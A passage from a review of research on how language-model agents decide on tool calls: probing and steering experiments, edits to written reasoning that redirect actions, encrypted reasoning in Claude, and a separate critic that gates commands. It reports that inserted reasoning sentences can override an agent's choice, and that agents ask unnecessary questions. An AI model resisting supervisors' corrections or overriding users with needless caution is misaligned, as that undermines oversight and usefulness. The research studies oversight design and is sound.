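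Mendi and Bent (2026) reach a different result in *Why2Speak*. Their agent follows a conversation among several people and has to speak or stay silent at each point. Speaking is the right choice at about 13% of these points, for instance when the group has accepted a wrong fact. They compared two versions of Qwen3-8B. The first is the original model, which writes out its reasoning before it chooses; they call this a reasoning policy. The second is a direct classifier, which they trained to give its choice immediately.

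| What predicts the choice | Reasoning policy (AUROC) | Direct classifier (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the prompt alone | 0.631 | 0.621 |
| Probe before any output | 0.664 | 0.997 |
| Probe 25%, 50% and 75% through the reasoning | 0.64 to 0.68 | No reasoning |
| Probe at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 | No reasoning |

For the reasoning policy, the early probe predicts the choice barely better than the words of the prompt do, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The probe's performance stays at that level through three quarters of the reasoning and then rises steeply. The method can detect an early choice, because it finds one in the direct classifier. Mendi and Bent conclude that the reasoning policy forms its choice late, while the classifier's choice is in place before it writes anything.

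*Why2Speak* also trained probes to identify what kind of help the conversation called for, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. Guessing among the five kinds would be right 20% of the time, and probes with shuffled labels reached about 29%. The real probe scored 51% before the reasoning and only 34% at the end. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a similar decline in an agent that moves around a grid. A probe for whether the agent held a key was 100% accurate before the reasoning and 89.5% accurate after it. In *Why2Speak*, information about the situation is therefore clearest early, and information about the choice appears late. The four-stage model would predict this order for analysis and decision. But the kind of help is a property of the conversation, so the early probe may show only that the model has processed what it read.

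Mendi and Bent caution that their main tests used short, reconstructed conversations, and that on full ones the early probe did have a modest lead over the baseline. They add that the late rise may be partly an artefact, because by the end of its reasoning the model may have written down its conclusion, where a probe can detect it.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the option the model was about to mention and the other to predict its final answer. On a synthetic puzzle, when Qwen3.5-4B was about to mention a wrong option, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time. The second was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. A probe that appears to have found a decision may therefore have found the next word instead. The result reversed with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode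 on multiple-choice questions, where the final answer was easier to predict than the upcoming option, even before the model had mentioned any option. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed between the two experiments, so Han and colleagues can't tell which of them caused the reversal.

A probe that beats a text baseline may still only be detecting properties of the prompt that the baseline misses. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that probes estimated the difficulty of a problem better than its length or a TF-IDF classifier did. A probe for tool use could beat its baseline in the same way, by estimating difficulty better. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found the opposite on a reasoning task, where a baseline with four simple features, such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe on data unlike the training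 data.

A probe's failure is ambiguous too. After a probe for the option that a model didn't choose stayed near chance in a preregistered test, *Before the Choice* (2026) noted that the information might be absent, or present in a form that the probe couldn't read. The same doubt applies to the flat part of the reasoning policy's curve. (Researchers can avoid probes by forcing the model to choose partway through its reasoning, as some of the text-editing experiments in the next section do.)

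The two main results may both be correct. The prompt often makes it plain whether a tool fits a request, but judging when to speak in a group is harder, so a model could choose a tool early and still decide late whether to speak. Nobody has yet run both tasks on one model with the same baseline. *Why2Speak* shows that, in models that started from the same weights, training can move the choice from the end of the reasoning to a point before it. A designer therefore can't assume that a given token separates analysis from decision in every agent, or even in the next version of the same agent.

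### How one verb changes the choice

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, switched off the model's reasoning. Without it, the first token that Qwen3-8B writes shows the choice, because that token is either a special marker that opens a tool call or the start of an ordinary reply. Asking the model to "write" a function often leads to a call, while asking it to "discuss" the same function can lead to a text reply. The researchers built 500 pairs of coding prompts that differed only in this verb and kept only pairs in which the verb changed the choice.

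The first experiment used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In the early layers, copying the activation at the verb from a "write" prompt into the matching "discuss" prompt made the model call the tool. In later layers, the activation at the last token of the prompt mattered instead. At layer 24 of 36, copying that single activation produced a call on every new prompt. Most of the difference between the two kinds of prompt built up in layers 20 to 23. In this setting, the choice therefore forms while the model processes one token, and any boundary between the stages lies between layers, not between tokens.

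Gong and colleagues averaged the difference between the paired activations at layer 24 and called the result the tool-call vector. Adding it turned all the text replies on new coding prompts into tool calls, and subtracting it stopped all the calls. The vector worked equally well for web searches, database queries and emails once the researchers had adjusted its length.

A harder test used recorded customer-service conversations with a telecom company, in which the model had 16 to 43 tools and between 5,385 and 15,690 tokens of earlier text. The researchers intervened at 200 points where the model would have called a tool and 200 where it would have replied in text. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of the calls, and adding it induced calls on 70.0% of the text turns. For a random vector of the same length, the rates were 1.5% and 0.0%. The vector clearly affects the choice in long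 conversations, but the model still made nearly two thirds of the calls after it was subtracted, so other information must also support the choice. Similar vectors worked in seven models from three families, with average rates in these conversations between 48% and 85%. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) also reports raising and lowering tool use in five models, and the best layers for doing so were roughly halfway through each network.

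Gong and colleagues then examined the source of the tendency to call a tool. An agent's prompt contains a role description, a list of tools and instructions on the format of a call. With all three, the probability of a call was 0.85 for a neutral request and 0.004 for one with a verb like "discuss". Without the format instructions, it was close to zero for both requests, and with only the format instructions, it was close to 1 for both. They conclude that verbs like "write" mostly preserve a tendency the prompt has already created, while verbs like "discuss" suppress it. The harness supplies the format instructions, so its designer affects the choice before the user asks for anything.

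### Asking the user or acting

Some of an agent's choices, such as whether to ask the user a question or act, determine whether a person takes part at all. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied an agent that manages a small workspace. For example, when a user tells it to ship the draft addressed to Sam and there is only one such draft, the agent may still ask which draft the user means. The models asked unnecessary questions like this on 36% of clear requests for Phi-4 and up to around 90% for others. Only five of thirteen model families were suitable for the study, because the experiments required a model that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests.

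Probes at the last token of the prompt predicted almost perfectly whether the model would ask a question. But on one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, a baseline that saw only the content of the prompt reached 0.93 to 0.99, so the researchers relied on a causal test instead. At one layer, they changed the activation along the probe's direction, past the value typical of episodes in which the model acted. This turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions, depending on the model. The researchers tested random directions only at a milder setting. There, random directions changed at most one case in 74, while the probe's direction changed 12% to 20% of cases in four of the models and 75% in Phi-4. The best layer varied by model, from 55% to 81% of the way through the network, so finding where the choice forms in one model doesn't show where it forms in another.

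The researchers trained a second probe for whether the request was ambiguous, which is part of the analysis stage. In four of the five models, this probe classified a request as clear even when the model went on to ask about it. In the two models where they tried it, pushing the activation further towards "clear" removed almost none of the questions (one of 74 and none of 76). The correct analysis was present in the activations, but the decision didn't depend on it. The exception was Phi-4, whose unnecessary questions tended to come when its activations did indicate more doubt.

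Analysis and decision can therefore be separate inside a model, even though one network produces both. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, report a similar separation for tool calls. They counted a tool as necessary if a model failed a question at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, four small models called a tool when they didn't need one, or didn't call one when they did, on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions. One probe predicted whether the tool was necessary and another whether the model would call it. In the late layers at the last token of the question, the two probes' weight vectors were nearly at right angles. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models often recognise that they need a tool but don't call one.

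This is weaker evidence than the ask-or-act experiment, partly because any two unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are likely to be nearly at right angles. The first probe was also trained on whether a tool was truly necessary, so it naturally matches the truth more often than the model's behaviour does. This makes most of the errors appear to arise between recognising the need for a tool and calling one. *ASA* (2026) points to a more ordinary cause of some missed calls. The model has to write an exact string and correctly formatted arguments, and it may fail at that even when a probe can detect the need for a tool almost perfectly.

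### Calls written out of order

All of these experiments assume that a model writes from left to right, so that "before the reasoning" and "before the call" are definite moments. Diffusion language models instead start with a block of blanks and fill it in over several rounds, in any order. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduces such an agent for chemistry, which fills in 64 tokens at a time. In its one illustrated example, the markers around the tool call and the structure of its arguments appeared early, while parts of the molecule the agent was asking about stayed blank until late.

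Their argument for this order uses a little information theory. Let *Z* be a risky choice that comes first in the text, such as which tool to use, and *R* a less risky detail that comes later, and let *C* be the preceding text. Give errors in them the costs *w*_Z and *w*_R, with *w*_Z larger. If the model's predictions are as good as possible, then filling in *R* first lowers the expected cost by

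(*w*_Z − *w*_R) · *I*(*Z*; *R* | *C*),

where *I* is the information that *Z* and *R* give about each other. The risky choice benefits from the detail, and the detail loses less by going first. The formula assumes ideal predictions, but the agent did perform well. It solved 89.0% of the single-turn chemistry tasks, against 69.1% for a left-to-right model of the same size with the same training examples.

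In such an agent, a thought may come before a call in the text even though the model finishes writing it after the call, and the model can revise both together within a block. A token's position therefore doesn't show when the choice to call the tool formed. The boundary at the harness remains, because the tool's result comes from outside the model.

To save time, the search agent *DLLM-Searcher* (2026) deliberately generates text out of order, completing its tool call first and continuing to reason while the search runs. According to *Metacognitive Decoding* (2026), it completes the call first by filling in the markers around it in advance and favouring the tokens between them. A supervisor can't check the full reasoning behind such a call before the search starts, because the model hasn't finished writing it. That may be acceptable for a web search but would be a poor design for refunds.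 *Continuous Interaction Diffusion* (2026) observes that DLLM-Searcher still keeps an explicit boundary around each call, and proposes replacing separate rounds of calls and results with a continuous exchange.

### Could a supervisor use a probe?

In two of the studies, software used probes to control a running model. Cheng and colleagues forced a tool call when their probe indicated that the model needed one and blocked it otherwise. On new arithmetic questions, this cut the share of wrong choices by Qwen3-8B from 41.6% to 9.4%. Zavattari and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-3B towards acting whenever one probe rated the request as clear and the other predicted that the model would ask a question. In three runs of 200 episodes, the number of interventions by an overseer, a program that followed a fixed rule, fell from 67, 65 and 72 to 9, 0 and 2. Telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions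 instead raised the number to 80, 66 and 82. People who checked the overseer's decisions afterwards mostly agreed with them, but nobody supervised the agent while it ran. The steering also made the agent act a little more often on requests that really were ambiguous, when it should have asked a question.

A supervisor could learn from this kind of probe that a tool call was likely, but not which charge the agent would refund or for how much. Nearly all of the experiments concern a choice between two options, such as calling or not calling, and Gong and colleagues did not examine whether the model picked the right tool or arguments. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) goes further, using probes to identify which earlier call supplies an argument for a later one. Such probes might show that a refund depends on the list of charges, but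 not that the agent never looked up the shipments.

The main experiments used open models with 2 to 24 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A company that uses a commercial model through its provider's service normally can't see the activations, so the provider would have to run the probe and pass on the result.

A supervisor would also gain little time from a probe. In the steering experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues, unsteered reasoning averaged between about 160 and 1,060 tokens, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Even a perfect probe at the start of the reasoning would give only as much warning as the time the model takes to write those tokens. After that, the harness has the complete call, including the tool's name and arguments.

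## Text-editing experiments: does the written reasoning decide the action?

An agent's thoughts could let a person intervene earlier than the finished tool call does. A clerk who saw "B is a duplicate, so I'll refund it" could correct that sentence before the agent named the refund tool. The correction would help only if the model's choice depended on the sentence. Even a probe that predicts a tool call before the reasoning starts doesn't show whether the reasoning then affects that call. Researchers have tested this more directly by changing only the reasoning and recording the action that follows.

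### When the choice settles

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports such tests on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a nine-by-nine grid maze. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it reads the whole maze as text, along with whether it holds the key, but sees none of its earlier moves. It writes its reasoning and then moves left, right, up or down. The median length of the reasoning was 1,480 tokens, or roughly a thousand words, which is long for such a small choice.

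To follow the choice as it formed, the researchers cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points per decision, usually about 20 tokens apart. At each cut they added a fixed phrase that forced an immediate answer, and read off the probabilities of the four moves. They did this for 1,276 decisions from 95 episodes. If *â*ₖ is the most probable move at cut *k*, the choice settles at the first cut after which that move never changes again:

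*k*\* = min { *k* : *â*ⱼ = *â*ₖ for every later cut *j* }.

The probability of the agent's final move averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the final quarter. The most probable move changed six times on average before it settled, and the median settling point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers found a sentence that stated the final choice and was not followed by any sentence naming a different move. The choice settled before that sentence in all but one of the 753, by a median of 523 tokens. A person who waits for the agent to state its move will therefore usually learn of it well after the choice has settled.

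However, the model still chose its move after it began reasoning. With no reasoning, the eventual move had an average probability of 0.34, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. In 63% of decisions, the text had already named at least one candidate move by the time the choice settled. The model seems to do much of its deciding in the first half of the reasoning, and mostly uses the second half to work out and check a move it already favours.

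A supervisor couldn't use the settling point as a live signal, because it depends on what happens later. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the model had an 8.9% chance of switching away from it at least once before the end.

### Correct beliefs and wrong moves

The belief-action gap itself is a measure of how far a move departs from what the model's own beliefs and preferences would favour. The researchers used probes to estimate the agent's beliefs, as a probability *q*(*s*) for each possible state *s* of the maze. They estimated the value *g*(*s*) that the agent places on each state by working backwards from its moves, looking for values that would make those moves the most attractive ones. If *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state that move *a* leads to, the gap for a move *a* is

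*R* = max over *a*′ of E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*′))] − E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*))],

where E is the average over *q*. In the researchers' constructed example, going right has an expected value of 2.47 and going up has 3.95, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 1.48.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, and 0.268 after the reasoning. The moves became more consistent with the estimated beliefs even though the beliefs became vaguer. The probe placed the agent in exactly the right cell 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and 13.1% after. These figures depend on a weak estimate of the agent's values, which predicted only 29.2% of new moves before the reasoning and 45.2% after.

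A simpler check supports the distinction between analysis and decision. At successive points in the reasoning for 46 decisions, the researchers separately asked the model six questions about its surroundings, such as whether there was a wall to its left. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but any of its answers changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 cases where the preference changed from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. In three other decisions, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. A supervisor who checks only the facts in an agent's reasoning could miss bad choices that follow a correct analysis.

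### Changing the reasoning

In the first editing experiment, the researchers gave the model the maze from one decision, A, followed by the start of the reasoning from another decision, B, which had led to a different move. They did this with 396 pairs, using the first 10%, 50% or 90% of B's reasoning. At all three lengths, the model gave B's move an average probability between 0.60 and 0.67, and A's move between 0.13 and 0.17. The effect of the shortest extracts is surprising, because early reasoning mostly describes the maze. The model may have relied on B's description of where the agent was, even though the prompt gave the correct position.

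The researchers could often change the agent's move by inserting a single sentence. It announced a double-check and then named the model's second choice as the correct move, without giving an argument. The table covers the 201 cases in which the inserted move differed from the one the agent had eventually made.

| Probability of the eventual move before the edit | Cases in which the forced answer became the inserted move |
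|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 and above | 62.5% |

A similar sentence that named no move changed the answer in only 9.6% of cases, so the effect came mainly from the sentence's content. But the researchers forced an answer immediately after the edit. If the agent had kept reasoning, it might have looked at the maze again and rejected the suggestion, so these rates may overstate how often an edit would change the final move.

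Edits to the model's activations had much less effect. The researchers targeted roughly the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where they could predict how decided the model was. Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering with a random vector. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with activations from reasoning that favoured another move produced that move in 20.8% of cases.

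Activation edits aren't always this weak, since steering changed many tool choices in experiments by Esakkiraja, Gong and their colleagues. The researchers who found the weak effect tried only certain layers and directions, and had no steering vector known to work in this model to test their method against. Their edit also left in place hundreds of tokens of earlier reasoning, which the model could still use when it answered.

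### How an edit can change a settled choice

It may seem contradictory that a choice settles halfway through the reasoning and that one later sentence can reverse it. The two results concern different texts. Let *g* be the agent's goal, *o* its observation and *y*₁…*y*ₖ the reasoning up to cut *k*. The settling point describes how

π(*a* | *g*, *o*, *y*₁…*y*ₖ)

changes as the model adds its own sentences. The editing experiment measures

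π(*a* | *g*, *o*, *y*₁…*y*ₖ, *e*),

where *e* is a sentence that the model did not write and probably would not have written at that point. The first probability can stay nearly constant for 500 tokens while the second is very different. A driver may likewise settle on a route long before setting off and still change it on hearing that a road is closed.

The model also has no record of its choice outside the editable text. It computes the probability of each move from that text, so a choice holds only while the text supports it. Reading the thoughts is a slow way for a supervisor to find out what the agent will do, but a supervisor who can rewrite them may be able to change the outcome until the agent writes its tool call.

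### Training can weaken the effect of the text

The maze results come from one model, and training can change how much a model relies on its written reasoning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, taught Qwen3-8B to judge actions in ALFWorld, the household game from the original ReAct experiments. In each training example, the model saw an expert's next action and an alternative that the untrained model had proposed, in random order. It reasoned about them and picked one. The reward depended on the pick and its format, not on the content of the reasoning.

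The researchers then tested the model on 400 new pairs. In one condition, the model reasoned freely. In another, they closed the reasoning block before the model could write anything in it. In a third, they inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action, as if the model had written it, and let the model write only the final choice.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
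| Right choice with its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Right choice with no reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Right choice after a wrong argument | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Picked the action that the wrong argument favoured | 81.75% | 28.25% |

(In the remaining cases with a wrong argument, the answer matched neither action.)

Before training, the model chose no better with its own reasoning than without it, yet an inserted argument nearly always determined its choice. Text can therefore control an action without improving it. After training, the model's own reasoning helped slightly, and it followed a wrong argument much less often, although such an argument still lowered its accuracy by about 36 percentage points.

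The training may have made the model less likely to accept whatever its reasoning block contains. But it also made the model much better at the task, and edits in the maze had less effect when the model was more confident, so greater confidence could also explain the result. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also didn't test inserting a correct argument when the agent is about to make a mistake, which is the edit a supervisor would want to make. A model that resists false reasoning is harder for an attacker to mislead, but it might also resist a supervisor's corrections.

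### Deciding before explaining

Some agents write the decision before the reasoning. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared both orders in models that control a car from camera images. In one task, the car had to navigate an underground car park by following signs and floor markings. The score was F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100.

When the model reasoned first, it scored 72.14. Replacing its reasoning with a fixed text that didn't match the scene lowered the score to 11.84. Keeping the model's own description of the scene but randomly reversing directions such as "left" and "right" lowered it to 16.80. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model follows the meaning of the reasoning and isn't just matching words. But their example of the reasoning ends by stating the turn to take, so a model that only copied the last direction it had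 written would also score lower when the directions were reversed.

The same edits had little effect on a second task, in which the model predicted points along the car's path. The average error rose from 1.83 metres to 2.00 with the mismatched text and to 1.88 with the reversed directions. A written direction almost completely determines the choice between left and right, but it barely constrains the car's exact position two metres further on. A tool call can also combine a choice between options with more detailed output, so a thought that names a tool might control which tool the agent calls but have less influence on an argument it doesn't mention.

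In the car park, the model scored slightly higher when it decided first and explained afterwards (74.50) than when it reasoned first. A model with no written reasoning scored 73.49. The reason-first and decide-first models were also trained differently, so the order of writing may not explain the whole difference. A third model, trained on an even mixture of both orders, gives a fairer comparison because the same weights can produce either order. It scored 71.71 when it reasoned first and 74.04 when it decided first.

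The mixed training also changed how much the reasoning mattered. Lin and colleagues measured this by replacing the reasoning *r* with blank padding *r̃* of the same length and recording the drop in the log-probability of the correct decision *d*:

*c*ᵣ = log *p*(*d* | *v*, *p*, *r*) − log *p*(*d* | *v*, *p*, *r̃*),

where *v* is the image and the *p* after it is the prompt. The average was 1.81 for the model that had always reasoned first and 0.31 for the mixed model when it reasoned first. Both wrote their reasoning in the same place, but one relied on it far more. A supervisor can't infer the effect of an edit from the position of the reasoning alone.

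Reasoning first sometimes helps. It raised the weakest driving model's score from 63.73 to 68.89, and a shorter, better-organised style of reasoning raised the strongest model's score from 72.14 to 73.85. The results also come from a car maker's private data and cover only single decisions, each about one scene. An agent that has to track a plan over dozens of steps may need its earlier thoughts more.

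If an agent writes its decision before its explanation, a person has no reasoning to edit before the choice is made. The harness could still hold the action until the model had written the explanation, which might help a person judge the action, but editing the explanation would not change the decision already written.

### The 2024 critique of ReAct

Before these experiments, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) had already questioned the value of thoughts. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, they argued that ReAct's success came mostly from the worked examples in its prompt. They changed those examples and reran ALFWorld with four models. The table gives the percentage of games the agents completed.

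| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts replaced by text with no information about the task | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Both examples taken from a different kind of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

The last row is the strongest evidence. The tasks shared most of their actions, such as searching cupboards and picking things up, but the agents almost always failed unless an example showed the same kind of task. With GPT-3.5 Instruct, examples of putting one object somewhere helped little on a task that required putting two objects there.

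The case against interleaving (alternating thoughts with actions) is also fairly strong. The three GPT models did better when the examples put all the thoughts first, and Claude 3 Opus did only a little worse. The evidence that the thoughts' content didn't matter is mixed, because Claude 3 Opus fell from 56.6% to 30.0% when the thoughts carried no information. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each played only 60 games, so one game changes a score by almost two percentage points.

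Verma and colleagues changed the examples but not the thoughts the agents wrote as they played, so their results explain what made the agents successful but do not measure whether a particular thought controlled the next action. They found that about 40% of the actions GPT-3.5 Instruct took straight after a thought were invalid, which suggests that its thoughts and actions were often poorly linked.

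Models trained to reason no longer depend on worked examples in this way. *Agentic Critical Training* gave its agents the task, their recent steps and the current observation, but no examples. Telling the original Qwen3-8B to think step by step raised its success rate in ALFWorld from 32.6% to 50.0%, but lowered it in the WebShop shopping task from 18.2% to 15.5%. After the full training, the model succeeded in 96.2% of ALFWorld games in familiar settings and 91.5% in unfamiliar ones.

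With training, designers don't have to find an example for every kind of task, but written reasoning still helps more in some cases than in others. The content of the reasoning clearly affects the actions of gpt-oss-20b, at least, because adding a sentence that named a move had a far larger effect than adding a similar sentence that didn't.

### Who can read and edit the thoughts

With the original ReAct agents, a researcher could edit a thought in the prompt and let the model continue from there. Yao and colleagues gave an example in which a person corrects an agent partway through a task. The example shows that thought editing is possible, but not how reliably it works.

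Anyone who runs an open model can still do this. The harness can stop the model at the end of a thought, let a person rewrite it, and then let the model write the tool call. If the call has already arrived, the harness can discard it and have the model write a new one from the edited thought. In the refund example, a clerk could replace "B is a duplicate" with "I should check whether this order went out in two parcels", and the agent might then look up the shipments. But the clerk would have to know to ask about parcels and read the thoughts in time. Few people would keep up with a thousand words per step, as in the maze.

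Claude's current interface doesn't allow this kind of edit, because developers must return the reasoning unaltered. Each thinking block contains a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the harness sends the block back with a tool result, Anthropic's server decrypts the signature to rebuild the original reasoning for the model. If the readable part of the block is empty, the server ignores any text a developer adds there. Anthropic warns that rebuilding the message or removing encrypted blocks causes an error. According to *Thinking encryption*, part of the Amazon Web Services documentation, the signature also lets the server check that Claude generated the block.

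Editing the optional summary wouldn't help either, because the model doing the work never receives it. Anthropic states that the summary preserves the key ideas of the reasoning and that withholding the full version prevents misuse. Several recent Claude models may refuse if asked to repeat their internal reasoning in an ordinary reply. A summary may be enough for a person to notice that an agent has misunderstood its task, but it is less suitable for finding the exact sentence to edit. In the car-park experiment, reversing a few direction words ruined the result.

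AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full thinking and the later Claude 4 models as returning only summaries. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, earlier Claude models such as Sonnet 4.5 dropped the thinking from previous turns, while Claude Opus 4.5 and models numbered 4.6 or higher keep it in their context. A mistaken thought can therefore stay in the model's context after the user sends a new message, and the user cannot correct it.

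A developer may be able to delete thoughts instead. Anthropic explains in a help article that, for certain accounts and models, changing the instructions, tools or messages before an earlier thinking block now causes an error. The developer can avoid the error by dropping the affected blocks, and the model then continues without seeing them. Deletion removes a bad argument but does not let the person replace it with a better one.

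Developers can't rewrite the encrypted reasoning in OpenAI's Codex, but anyone can run OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on their own machine, and researchers could make all the edits in the maze experiments on that model. The evidence that editing thoughts works therefore comes from models whose users can make such edits, and nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can easily repeat the experiments on Claude or Codex.

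The progress updates that some Claude models write before a tool call are easier to read. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model writes that the code never refreshes an expired token and that it is about to edit a file to fix this. A person can therefore see a reason alongside the proposed action. But the update comes back as another thinking block, so the developer has to return it unmodified too.

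The remaining option is to tell the agent in an ordinary message that it is wrong. A control in the maze experiments suggests that this may be much weaker than an edit. After giving the model reasoning from the wrong decision, the researchers added an explicit instruction to disregard it. The instruction changed the forced answer in 5.8% of cases and produced the intended move in only 1.0%. Unlike the sentence inserted in the other experiment, the instruction did not name the move to make, so a more specific message might work better. A clerk who isn't sure the agent has taken the message into account can still check the next tool call before it runs.

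## System experiments: a check between the proposed call and its execution

A clerk can check a tool call without knowing when the model chose it or whether the written reasoning led to it. The check only has to happen after the model writes the call and before the harness runs it. At that point the harness can run the call, refuse it and return an error, or alter it. The harness can also fill in part of the call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a refund tool with no arguments, where ordinary code adds the order number.

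### DeReAct's separate critic

The check can come from a person, a fixed rule or another model. Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeReAct*, tested the last of these. They object that the single model in a ReAct agent authorises its own actions and certifies that its own task is complete. DeReAct gives these two jobs to separate models, a critic and a context manager, and leaves the rest to a proposer, which the paper calls the Brain. Each step works as follows:

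1. The proposer reads a summary of the established facts, *x*ₜ, and part of the raw history. It writes a thought *i*ₜ and a command *c*ₜ.
2. The critic reads *x*ₜ, *i*ₜ and *c*ₜ. It returns a decision *d*ₜ, which is 1 to accept and 0 to reject, and a confidence κₜ between 0 and 1.
3. The harness runs the command only if *d*ₜ = 1 and κₜ ≥ 0.7. Otherwise nothing in the environment changes, and the proposer receives the critic's objection.
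4. After a command runs, the context manager reads the result and writes a new summary to replace the old one. The summary should contain only facts that the environment supports, without the proposer's unverified reasoning.
5. The context manager also declares the task complete or tells the agent to continue. When the proposer submits a final answer, the context manager can veto it.

On coding tasks, the critic checks only for security problems and syntax errors. On general questions, it checks only for syntax errors and clear violations of the question's requirements, such as an answer in the wrong units. Its instructions for these questions forbid it to reject a command for being a poor strategy. The coding prompt tells a critic with confidence below 0.7 to prefer approval, but under the rule in step 3, the harness treats an approval at that confidence as a rejection.

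The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require search and tool use, and SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to fix real software bugs, with 489 usable tasks. Each system attempted every task three times. The critic was always Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The context manager was also Haiku, except when Claude Opus 4.5 was the proposer, in which case it was a second copy of Opus. The table shows plain ReAct's average success rate and the change in percentage points from adding the critic, the context manager or both.

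| Benchmark and proposer | ReAct | Critic only | Context manager only | Both (DeReAct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9% | +0.7 | +4.9 | +6.5 |
| GAIA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% | +1.2 | +4.4 | +4.2 |
| GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6% | −2.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 37.0% | +6.6 | −3.5 | +7.0 |
| SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | +2.4 | +3.3 | +5.2 |
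| SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.9% | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

DeReAct helped the weaker proposers and made almost no difference to Opus. Sonnet's gain on GAIA could be due to chance (*p* = 0.17), but the other gains for Qwen3 and Sonnet were statistically significant.

Only the critic checks a proposed command before it runs. On its own, it made a large difference in one of the six cases, Qwen3 on coding tasks, where it rejected about a third of the proposed commands. In the full system, it rejected only 1% to 2% of the commands from Sonnet and Opus, so it had little chance to raise their scores. Success rates are also a poor measure of a safety check. Blocking a single command that would delete a customer database could justify thousands of uneventful approvals, but the benchmarks ran in sandboxes and didn't measure harm.

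The critic's rejection rate depended on what it could see. When it read the context manager's summary instead of the raw history, the share of Qwen3's commands it rejected rose from 4.3% to 28.1% on GAIA and fell from 32.6% to 16.2% on SWE-bench. Vohra and colleagues attribute the drop on SWE-bench to fewer mistaken rejections.

A weak checker can also make a strong agent worse. In one variant on GAIA, Haiku managed the context for Opus and vetoed 95.9% of its final answers, and the success rate fell by 5.0 points. With Opus in both roles, the veto rate was 55.7% and the success rate did not fall. The vetoes had some benefit even without a higher score. Another model read the records and found that the share of runs in which Opus admitted to guessing fell from 21.0% to 15.1%.

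Some of DeReAct's gains may come from doing more work. On GAIA, the typical run with Qwen3 grew from 7 steps to 28, and the average cost of a run with Opus rose from $1.70 to $4.85. On SWE-bench, where tests clearly show when the job is done, Opus cost $3.94 per run with or without the extra models. Plain ReAct didn't get the same budget, so the experiment can't separate the effect of independent checking from the effect of longer runs.

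### What DeReAct separates

DeReAct separates the decision stage from the action stage. Whatever justification the proposer generates, it can't execute a command that the critic has rejected. It also can no longer end the episode. But the proposer still writes its thought and its command in a single response, so analysing the situation and choosing the action remain joined. The context manager does some of the analysis when it records what a result establishes, but the proposer also reads recent raw results and can interpret them itself.

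This arrangement could still allow an unverified refund for order 4417. The critic would receive the thought that charge B is a duplicate and the command to refund it. A critic with these instructions would probably accept the command because it is well formed and matches the customer's request. The context manager might detect that nobody had looked up the shipments and not mark the task complete, but the refund would already have been issued.

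The critic and the context manager are also less independent than the diagram of separate models suggests, because the prompts for both include the proposer's thought. A plausible but wrong argument could therefore influence the models meant to check it. Vohra and colleagues didn't test a version that hides the thought. Keeping unverified reasoning out of the summary also depends on how well the context manager follows its instructions. A judge model rated the summaries good in 97% of sampled runs when Opus wrote them for Opus, but in only 37% when Haiku wrote them for Qwen3 on coding tasks.

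A person could replace the critic without any change to the rest of the loop, and every command would then be at level 5 on the ten-point scale. With Opus on SWE-bench, that person would review about 35 steps in a typical run. Vohra and colleagues list workflows with a person in the loop, and actions with real side effects, among the settings they did not test.

### When the model waits and when the tool waits

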